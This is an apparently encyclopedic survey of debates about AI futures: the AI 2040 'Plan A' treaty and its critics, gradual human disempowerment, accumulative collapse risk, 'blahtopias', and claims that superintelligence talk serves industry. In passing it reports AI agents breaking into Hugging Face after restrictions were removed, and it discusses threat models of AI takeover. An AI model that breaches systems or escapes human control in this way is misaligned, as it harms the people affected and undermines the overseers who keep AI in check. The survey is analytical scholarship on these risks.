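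Narayanan and Kapoor would probably expect most jobs to survive, since they think AI will spread slowly. Windfall Trust reports that critics of Plan A dispute its assumptions about how fast AI would spread and how much progress automated research would bring. The LessWrong reviewer suspects that the scenario errs in the opposite direction. He expects the real future to be stranger and harder for people to understand than the scenario, as it usually is when compared with science fiction.

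### Whether governments would agree

Semafor, a news site, compared Plan A to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Csaba Tóth, a reader of the launch post, objected that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, so they wouldn't think of a treaty with China as the answer to AI. If they became frightened of superintelligence, he would expect the American government to take over the AI companies, which would be a simpler promise to make in an election. He doubts that any government that believed in the danger would leave the technology in private hands.

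The team's answer is most convincing on China. Chinese leaders also worry about losing control of AI and about social disruption, and because they are currently behind, an enforced tie would improve their position. But for the same reason, the deal is less attractive to Americans who think they are winning. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming a wise American president, which is acceptable in a recommendation but doesn't make such a president more likely.

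Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo put the chance of governments adopting the plan at 5–20%, though Lawfare mentions in its introduction to another interview with him that he had already changed his estimate. Even if governments did adopt it, he thinks the chance of catastrophe would be about 15%. The team recommends the plan anyway because it thinks continuing the present race would be worse.

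The team doesn't expect companies to slow down enough on their own. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo polled an audience of about 100 on this at a talk, some 40% of whom worked for leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or about one month of extra safety work. The show of hands wasn't a proper survey, but many of those voting had inside knowledge of the companies.

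If China refused, the United States could start alone. Larsen wants someone to work out a "domestic-first" version, in which the American government regulates its own companies strictly enough to make an AI takeover unlikely. Other countries might do the same without a treaty, and if they didn't, the United States could seek an agreement later. But this approach revives the fear of falling behind that stopped the United States from acting alone before.

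### If the agreement breaks down

The plan has an end date mainly because Alexander doesn't expect the agreement to last forever. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START lasted a few decades before they collapsed, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make inspections harder, as they would under Aguirre's caps, and a country with hidden chips would get closer to building superintelligence every year. Alexander therefore wants people to finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two.

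In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a broken agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Companies would accumulate chips throughout the 2030s while the agreement stopped them from using those chips to race. If their stock grew fourfold each year, they could have about 1,000 times as many chips after five years. They would also have a public collection of powerful algorithms that nobody was allowed to use. A country that left the agreement could start using both almost immediately, and by then many more countries and companies would be able to try.

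How much this objection matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Davidson says that if the ordinary race had a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented AI research from suddenly accelerating, a failed Plan A could create a danger that didn't exist before. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear this failure than people who are already convinced that AI will kill everyone.

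Total research transparency makes the problem worse because it gives every rival the leaders' methods. The countries in the scenario try to limit this by improving their AI mostly through larger training runs, which inspectors can see, rather than better algorithms, which anyone can copy. That makes the published research less dangerous but requires more chips, which also makes the problem worse.

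The team's main answer to Davidson is mutually assured compute destruction, since a country can't race with chips that its rivals have destroyed. Larsen also takes seriously a version of Plan A that limits chips more tightly and algorithms less. This would leave less computing power for a cheat to redirect, and he thinks it would be easier to enforce. Growth would probably be slower and the dividend smaller, but that seems acceptable if an agreement is as fragile as the history of arms control suggests. Another alternative, which the team calls Plan S, halts all frontier progress for at least a few years and possibly until researchers solve alignment.

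### Why the team wrote a hopeful scenario

*AI 2027* described two outcomes that its authors didn't want, and the team decided that it should also recommend something "actually good". Alexander says this recommendation, Plan A, is meant as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

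The AI Futures Project also thinks most AI policies look better in summary than they would in a detailed story. Its remedy is "scenario scrutiny", which means describing, year by year, how a policy succeeds. Someone who has to do this will notice when a step makes no sense or has unpleasant side effects. The method worked reasonably well on Plan A. The plan specified how many chips companies would accumulate, so Davidson could identify the danger of that stockpile, whereas a call for "international cooperation" would have given him much less to criticise.

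Semafor's reporter wondered whether a hopeful message about prosperity would persuade more people than fear had. Kokotajlo told him that the team was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion and would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing". He hoped that "more savvy people" would use the work to write a more inspiring plan. He does still want politicians to know about it. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, the Washington Post reported that he expects a moment when an American president panics about AI, and hopes that people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then.

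A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that the scenario would reach anyone in government, because much of it is too "out there" for them. *AI 2027* was also long and strange, yet Vice President JD Vance read it and found it worrying. However, that scenario was frightening, and a hopeful one may be less likely to reach the White House.

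## Futures in which people lose control gradually

*Plan A* accepts that most people would come to depend on a government dividend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats such dependence as a danger in itself. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

In this account, people lose control without a rogue machine or a sudden jump in capability. Companies, officials and ordinary people each hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and eventually the institutions people live under no longer depend on them. A small committee holds all the power in the better ending of *AI 2027*, whereas in this future possibly nobody does.

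### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures treat people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these institutions need people. A government funded by taxes does better if its citizens are educated and earning, and even a dictator needs police officers to do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need protects people more than elections do. They think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

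In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages have stayed at around 60% of national income for more than a century. A commuter can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because she earns a wage herself. If AI did everyone's work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to sell them coffee.

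Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do, whereas AI might do both. Employers would have other reasons to switch to AI. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, whereas training a person takes years. Employers would also avoid most of the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers. The change could speed up if students expect AI to do a job soon, because fewer of them would train for it and employers who can't find staff would turn to AI sooner.

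The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear. If AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, though, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from reappearing, so the example also shows people noticing a problem and fixing it.

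Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to get food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and power. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They also quote Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of extinction scenarios, who puts the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AGI at 50%.

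Relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if people also stop owning the companies or courts stop enforcing their ownership. Until then, somebody can spend the profits on food. Kulveit and colleagues cite as a warning England's landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people and did not starve.

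### From lower wages to weaker votes

The link from the economy to politics is the easiest part of the argument to check, because it consists of steps that each depend on an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI does most work more cheaply than people, so wages fall as a share of national income | Displaced workers don't find enough new work, as they did after earlier automation |
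| Most households lose income and spending power | Few households own much of the AI economy, and governments don't redistribute on an unprecedented scale |
| Governments get most of their revenue from AI companies | Governments can tax those companies, which may be able to move abroad or resist |
| Leaders have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them | Leaders care more about where revenue comes from than about elections or the law |
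| Citizens can't force leaders to listen | Strikes no longer hurt anyone, and AI replaces the police and soldiers who might refuse orders |

People could get richer while gradually losing control. Suppose the economy grows tenfold and wages fall from 60% of it to 10%. If output starts at 100, total wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers are two-thirds better off. But if the government taxes wages and profits at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from wages falls from 60% to 10%.

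Healthy wages in the early years wouldn't disprove the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a path, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. This may be right, but it means the most obvious evidence against the theory would arrive too late to be much use.

Governments could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state rather than the economy for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes, leaving them with less political power. Giving households shares in AI companies may protect them better than a government payment, because shareholders have a legal claim to the profits, whereas a parliament could cut the payment in its next budget. But a government that no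 longer feared its citizens could confiscate the shares too.

The claim that leaders' priorities depend on where the state's revenue comes from rests partly on evidence from "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and need other people's consent less. Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has enormous oil revenue and is still a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Countries with strong institutions might therefore remain democratic after losing wage taxes, while a government that is already barely accountable could become much worse.

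### Small harms that add up to a collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen in a society that works smoothly, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a society that becomes more fragile until it breaks. She calls an existential risk "decisive" if a single abrupt event could cause the catastrophe, as in most stories about superintelligence, and "accumulative" if many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Some definitions exclude accumulative risk, such as that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event".

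In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and articles are so common that people can hardly hold a sensible public discussion. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Criminals can break into homes through ordinary connected devices such as refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids.

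Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down critical grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Governments might have contained such a crisis in a healthier world, but years of manipulation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Each country is too busy with its own emergency to help others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The blackout in this story is as sudden as anything in *AI 2027*, but the weakening before it is gradual, so Kasirzadeh wants regulators to look for that weakening. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The network would supplement central control of the most advanced AI, which she thinks is still needed for decisive risks.

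Kasirzadeh is less convincing about why the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years. For a collapse to be permanent, something would have to stop survivors from rebuilding, and she offers little explanation beyond the number of things that go wrong at once. She allows for a weaker version of her theory, in which small harms add up to a catastrophe that isn't existential. That version is much easier to believe, and would be reason enough for the monitoring.

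Toby Walsh describes a similar but less dramatic path in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026). He ranks five ways AI could end humanity and calls social decline perhaps the most likely. In this scenario, AI causes mass unemployment, spreads misinformation, divides politics and replaces human relationships with artificial companions, and society slowly loses the ability to support human life "at any scale". Walsh gives the scenario only a few sentences and doesn't explain how loneliness and misinformation would leave people unable to grow food.

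Walsh also objects to the paperclip story on the grounds that lawsuits and public anger would get in the way, but he doesn't apply this objection to social decline. He notes that people are already resisting new data centres, and they could presumably resist social decline too. In his defence, a data centre needs permission and has an owner whom its neighbours can sue, whereas nobody needs permission to do things that make a country lonelier. That is a good reason to expect a slow response, but it falls far short of showing that social decline would lead to extinction.

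### Comfortable futures that are poor in what matters

A future could be disappointing even if no one is killed or oppressed. The blogger Ozy Brennan calls such futures "blahtopias". *Blahtopias* (Brennan, 2026) takes one example from Clara Collier's essay on the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, where aristocrats had almost unlimited leisure and some of the best art in Europe. The Duke of Saint-Simon spent most of his life there on lawsuits about heraldic emblems and who could wear which ceremonial hat in front of a duke. Courtiers went to Molière's plays to see who else had come.

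In Brennan's other example, AI fills each person's feed with videos, gambling and pornography designed to keep that person scrolling. Many people no longer have to work, so they scroll all day. Since no two people have seen the same material, they would have little to talk about if they met.

Brennan's friends replied that anyone could choose to do something better, such as learning blacksmithing or quantum physics. Brennan thinks this is true of these friends, who are unusually curious and independent, but that most people need more help from society. A reader of the essay's draft was more worried about children. A child who grows up with an AI companion that is always available and never disappoints may not discover that there are other ways to live.

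Another question is who gets to decide that someone else's life is "blah". Brennan, who is transgender and polyamorous, dislikes being told that an unconventional life must be sad, and accepts that moralists have often been wrong about such things. Brennan replies that people who live unconventionally may really like their lives, whereas the feed keeps people scrolling whether or not they feel good afterwards. Asking whether people like their lives is a sensible test for adults who remember living differently, but it works less well for the child, who might sincerely prefer the companion because it is all she has known.

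The journalist Kelsey Piper has a related worry, that the economy might grow a hundredfold or more and leave most people with little to look forward to. Her essay annoyed Richard Hanania, who replied with *Humans Were Never in Control*. That title points to a fair challenge to all these arguments, since ordinary people have never had much say over the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that these systems have broadly given people what they want and could do so far less reliably in future.

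Blahtopias also make gradual disempowerment easier to imagine, because people who are comfortable and entertained have less reason to resist. If the condition were permanent, it might meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, though many of the people living in it would not consider it one.

### Whether people would correct the course

The main objection to these accounts is that people would act to stop the loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In Kasirzadeh's paper, for example, when citizens resist surveillance, governments watch them more closely, and protests after the blackout only add to the chaos. Jedlička thinks this treats technology as the driver of history and people as onlookers.

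A stronger form of the objection is that workers would still have their votes while wages were falling, and they would be a majority with an obvious grievance. A party that promised to tax AI companies or reserve certain jobs for people ought to do very well. Courts could enforce the rights people already have. Businesses that sell to the public would want the public to have money, so some would support redistribution too. Pensioners already show that people can live largely on state payments and remain politically powerful, because they vote. Anyone who predicts that all these corrections will fail should explain why.

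Jedlička offers historical evidence that people do resist. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won rules about its use. Jedlička suggests that the skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better at organising than earlier workers. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, so their example is stronger evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

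Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent". Jedlička also doubts that it would be global, because he expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths as a result of their different institutions. If even one large country kept its people in charge, voters elsewhere could see that it was possible.

The "social singularity" in his title is a point at which people's expectations about superintelligence change society enough to redirect AI. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. With AI, fear of the predicted outcome might instead lead people to prevent it. The calls for a slowdown after the Hugging Face break-in could be a mild case, but they followed a dramatic event, and gradual disempowerment may never produce one.

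Jedlička finds it implausible that people would lose control smoothly and with little opposition, but he doesn't claim that gradual disempowerment is impossible. He thinks it could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it, and that governments might crush the revolt and become stronger. He also warns that having survived earlier technologies doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive this one.

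Kulveit and colleagues do address why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. One reason is that companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so that example supports both sides. Competition between countries is a more serious obstacle. Voters might limit AI at home and then find their country poorer and militarily weaker than rivals that didn't, so every election would bring pressure to relax the limits.

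The point about redistribution comes closest to the mechanism critics ask for, because voters get exactly what they demanded and still end up with less power. But it doesn't explain why voters would demand only money when they could also demand a legal right to their share of AI profits, or a ban on replacing soldiers and police with machines.

Much therefore depends on whether governments automate their armies and police before most people lose their wages. If they do, citizens may have no means of forcing a correction by the time they want one. If wages fall first, citizens have years to use their votes. Neither side offers a way to estimate which will happen first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would help, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. They also propose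 remedies, such as taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important industries and developing AI "delegates" that represent people's interests. But they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a plausible plan for solving the whole problem.

### What this view shares with slow diffusion

Kulveit and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on more than their conclusions suggest. Neither group's argument depends on a sudden leap to superintelligence. Both groups focus on companies, laws and governments, and both hold that giving each AI system the right goals would not be enough to keep society safe.

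Researchers disagree about whether people will stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people supervising AI, because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close supervision to lose to those that don't, and think AI will eventually work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check. Both predictions could come true at different times. Supervision is worth paying for while AI makes many mistakes, but once it makes very few, supervisors mostly add expense. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must become more reliable before it is widely adopted, but that reliability would remove a commercial reason for keeping people in control.

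They also draw different conclusions from slow change. For Narayanan and Kapoor, decades of gradual adoption give institutions time to adapt. Twenty years would include at least four or five general elections in most democracies, which is a real advantage over a takeover that lasts months. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what institutions would be adapting to. A hospital could spend twenty years testing every new system carefully, adopt only those that proved reliable, and still end up with no doctor who can read a scan.

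## The view that talk of superintelligence serves those who build it

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about where AI is taking society. Other critics think politicians and journalists make a mistake before that argument starts, by accepting superintelligence as the main thing to discuss. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He writes that while people debate whether a future machine will kill everyone, they aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device plans her route and monitors her bathroom breaks.

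O'Sullivan cares less about whether AGI is coming than about who gains when people believe it is. His objection could hold even if the forecasts were right, because a company can profit from them just as easily either way.

### Shared pictures of the future

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a picture of the future that guides choices in the present. By her definition, a group shares the picture, institutions keep it stable, and people perform it in public. One engineer's dream of a city on the Moon might become a sociotechnical imaginary if a government created and funded an agency to build the city and invited schoolchildren to watch the launches.

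Descriptions of AI's future can help bring that future about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research comparing the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. A government that invests on this basis needs a return, and one that makes promises has to keep them, so changing course becomes harder.

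Oldenburg and Papyshev examined how depictions of AI risk might limit what governments consider doing. They identified three camps by what each regards as the main danger, and analysed one manifesto from each. For people who fear extinction, they chose *The Problem* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For "accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen. For critical AI scholars, who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias, they chose the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded.

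Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same four groups of questions about each text: what society would be like, who would win or lose and which values mattered, whether AI continued earlier progress or broke with it, and whether people could still change its course.

| Text | What is at stake | Who should decide | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Survival or extinction | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" | AI disempowers people and wipes them out |
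| Andreessen | Abundance or stagnation | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Fear and regulation hold everyone back |
| DAIR | Justice or deeper inequality | The communities AI affects, who may refuse to build it | Powerful groups use AI to entrench their position |

Their main finding is that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's own remedy, which leaves little room for other policies. This criticism extends to the critical scholars, whose side O'Sullivan broadly takes. DAIR rejects the idea that technology has a course of its own, but they read it as believing instead that existing institutions will always turn AI towards injustice. They add that some critical scholars make reform sound futile, yet they also credit this camp with influencing the European Union's AI Act, which is itself a reform.

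The word "unless" weakens the finding that these texts treat the future as fixed. A doctor who tells a patient that she will die without an operation isn't a fatalist, and MIRI's warning has the same form. By this standard, almost any urgent call to action would be fatalistic. It is more telling that each text recommends one remedy and dismisses the others, though that is the purpose of a manifesto. *AI 2040* also treats extinction as a danger, but it discusses several versions of its plan as well as a complete halt.

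The study examines only one text per camp, so it can't show how common these views are. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, so the claim that the ideas narrow policy remains a hypothesis. They recommend "pragmatic" regulation, in which governments would record the harms AI causes, test rules on a small scale, revise them and compensate victims. This resembles the way nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, though Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open whether the comparison holds for an AI catastrophe that nobody survives.

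### Fear as advertising

Critics often combine four accusations. They say talk of superintelligence makes the industry's products look better than they are, gives companies authority over their own regulation, hides uses of AI that would help ordinary people, and distracts from present harms. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The accusation about flattery starts from the fact that companies don't usually tell customers a product might kill them. ScheerPost (2026) points out that Ford doesn't launch a pickup truck by describing how much deadlier it will make the roads. AI companies, however, need investors to believe in a revolution. They can't justify a trillion-dollar valuation with a program that makes office work a little easier and still has some faults, but a program that could destroy civilisation sounds as if it might be worth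 that much.

The timing of some warnings has encouraged this suspicion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $965 billion and had just filed to sell shares to the public when it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Critics call this "doom marketing". The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that Anthropic and similar companies warn of danger and then raise tens of billions of dollars.

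Quanta Magazine (2026) offers better evidence for this view than timing does. AI companies publish "system cards", documents that describe how they trained a model and how it failed. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included a frightening story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then repeated such stories to a wide audience. The omission, which anyone can check, made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI left the details out to sell anything.

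The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, notes that the threat AI executives describe has changed. Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, while he and other executives now talk more about AI destroying jobs. This change would make sense as a sales tactic, because an employer who hears that AI will replace office workers has a reason to buy it. But executives might also talk more about jobs because their products have become better at doing them.

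Companies can boast about AI's power without mentioning extinction. Jensen Huang, whose chip company Nvidia has made enormous profits from the AI boom, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Critics sometimes blur the distinction between claims that AI will be powerful and warnings that it could cause extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in their review of research on existential risk from AI, list Andreessen among the people who helped bring that agenda into American policymaking, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev chose his manifesto as an example of the opposite view. Andreessen profits if investors expect superintelligence, and he has good reason to tell them it will be safe.

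Some people would still be suspicious even if the companies were completely honest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an ordinary manager, who mostly uses AI to search for things and improve emails, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day watching new models improve. The employee's sincere account of what is coming would sound like hype to the manager. In 2023, The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* could still describe the industry's products as narrow systems that companies made to seem more advanced by hinting at AGI. Since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it has been harder to explain all the alarming claims as salesmanship.

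### Authority over the rules

O'Sullivan's more serious accusation is that talk of superintelligence gives power to the companies building it. If superintelligence is coming and only a few companies understand it, their executives become humanity's "reluctant guardians", and public debate looks like a luxury. The companies can then argue that they must keep building because a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* is blunter, saying that Amodei wants to write his own rules, as any chief executive would.

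O'Sullivan cites as evidence the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. Whatever the employees believed about saving humanity, the board had formal authority to restrain OpenAI's chief executive and couldn't do so. The episode is a good reason not to rely on a company's promises to police itself, but it is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders believed their own warnings.

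Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. In 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies use a new tactic. They draw attention to huge future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem small. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

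That speech suggests that the warning made voluntary rules more attractive, but one speech isn't enough to show it. Kayser-Bril also overstates the companies' role in the warnings, since he attributes the Center for AI Safety's statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. But he doesn't insist that there was a conspiracy. He thinks executives probably noticed that the story was useful and took advantage of it, which they could have done while fully believing it.

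Talk of superintelligence may also help companies excuse carelessness. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI was negligent to remove restrictions from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and suspects that the company justified this by the grandeur of its goal. That is a guess, and ordinary competition could have led to the same shortcuts.

AI companies reply that they are only warning people about an inevitable future, according to a BBC article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Many critics object to the word "inevitable." De Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that if nobody can alter the pace of AI, democratic politics becomes a performance. Aguirre, who fears superintelligence and wants to ban it, objects to talk of inevitability for much the same reason. A person can therefore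 reject the companies' claim to authority and still take the danger seriously.

### The uses that nobody describes

In 2023, The New Republic's *How Big Tech Is Ruining the Dream of AI* complained that the public had to choose between "gimmicky chatbots or total annihilation". It imagined an AI agent that joins a woman's appointment with her neurosurgeon and helps her ask about the risks of each treatment. Another agent notices early signs of a developmental problem in a baby, so that treatment can start years sooner. Neither agent is superintelligent or threatens human extinction, and most people would understand why they might want one.

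The New Republic suggests that technology leaders avoid promising real improvements because the public could then hold them to account. It criticizes Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) for the same neglect, since the book predicts that machines will provide food and shelter but treats this as a detour on the way to a superior form of consciousness.

This complaint is now partly out of date, because Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a year later, and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* both promise many benefits. But these are mostly cures and abundance for humanity in general, which doesn't tell the woman with the neurosurgeon what she could use next week. Millions of software developers now work with AI agents, but Newport, in *Who Asked For This?*, doubts that chatbots have yet improved ordinary people's lives as much as the iPod did, and those people still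 hear relentless dark predictions.

O'Sullivan lists other neglected possibilities. Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand have developed rules that let a community decide together how others may use its data. Unions have negotiated for the right to audit the software that manages their members. Small, locally run systems support farming and health care in poorer countries.

These two lists don't fit together well. The New Republic calls for highly capable agents in everyone's pocket and welcomes the prospect of AGI, while O'Sullivan prefers modest systems under local control. They agree that the public hears too little about either. To show that talk of superintelligence is the reason, though, they would have to rule out more ordinary explanations. An agent that advises patients might be unreliable, a hospital might fear lawsuits, and a union's data project might have no money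 for publicity.

### The distraction argument

Emily Bender, a linguist who often criticises the AI industry, told the BBC that companies use frightening claims to distract from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument, without accusing anyone of bad faith, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, another Noema essay. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about, so making extinction by AI a global priority would leave less attention for something else.

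In their essay, Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike. Everyone agrees that a large strike would be terrible, but governments spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and they have more urgent problems. Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they don't call for an end to research on extinction. They also warn that some remedies conflict and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, worry that limits on open models could protect monopolies.

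Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of the distraction argument from the media and rebuilt them as premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.
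2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The premise about the four effects makes empirical claims about cause and effect, which reasoning about companies' motives cannot establish. The premise that links those effects to distraction also relies on an empirical claim, that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, although it looks more like a matter of definition.

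Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the four effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, where they usually play risks down. Companies also sometimes address present problems instead of changing the subject to the distant future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

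The last example is weak, because a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still focus its lobbying on the future. Extinction talk may also attract investment even if evidence for this is lacking. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data would help people now but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

The version in Noema depends only on time and money being limited, and on people who stopped worrying about extinction spending some of what they saved on present harms. It doesn't depend on any of the four effects. The second assumption is also empirical and could be wrong, since an editor who drops an article about extinction might replace it with one about football. Researchers have tested for distraction with experiments and counts of news coverage, which are better evidence than either essay.

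Bareis and colleagues are harsher about the research on extinction itself. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that many made bold claims with little support and few discussed the power of large technology companies. They borrow the term "wishful worries" for problems that people would rather have than their actual ones. But their review excluded books and blogs, where people who fear superintelligence have published much of their case, so weak journal papers don't show that the whole case is weak.

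### Interests on both sides

Self-interest explains the executives' warnings better than it explains everyone else's. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the following year and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, a criticism unlikely to have been meant as advertising. Many academics with no obvious financial interest in AI companies also signed the statement on extinction.

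Critics reply that influence can be indirect. LPE Project, a site about law and political economy, stresses that the billionaire investor Peter Thiel gave important early funding to Yudkowsky's institute. O'Sullivan makes a broader point about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. Its donors have funded AI safety research, and he thinks this influenced which questions young researchers study. That is plausible, but funding also influences what critics of AI companies study. If Thiel hoped to promote the AI industry, his money was poorly spent, since the institute now wants to ban the industry's central project.

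Another reply is that warnings invite regulation. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity gives politicians a strong reason to control it, so Swoboda and colleagues consider this a risky way to avoid rules. Kayser-Bril thinks industries so rarely exaggerate their own dangers that doing so must be a clever strategy, but the same rarity could equally suggest that some executives mean what they say. Executives may still welcome certain rules. A large company can afford expensive safety tests that would ruin a small competitor. Anthropic also risked little by suggesting a slowdown, because its suggestion applied only if its global rivals agreed and someone could enforce it.

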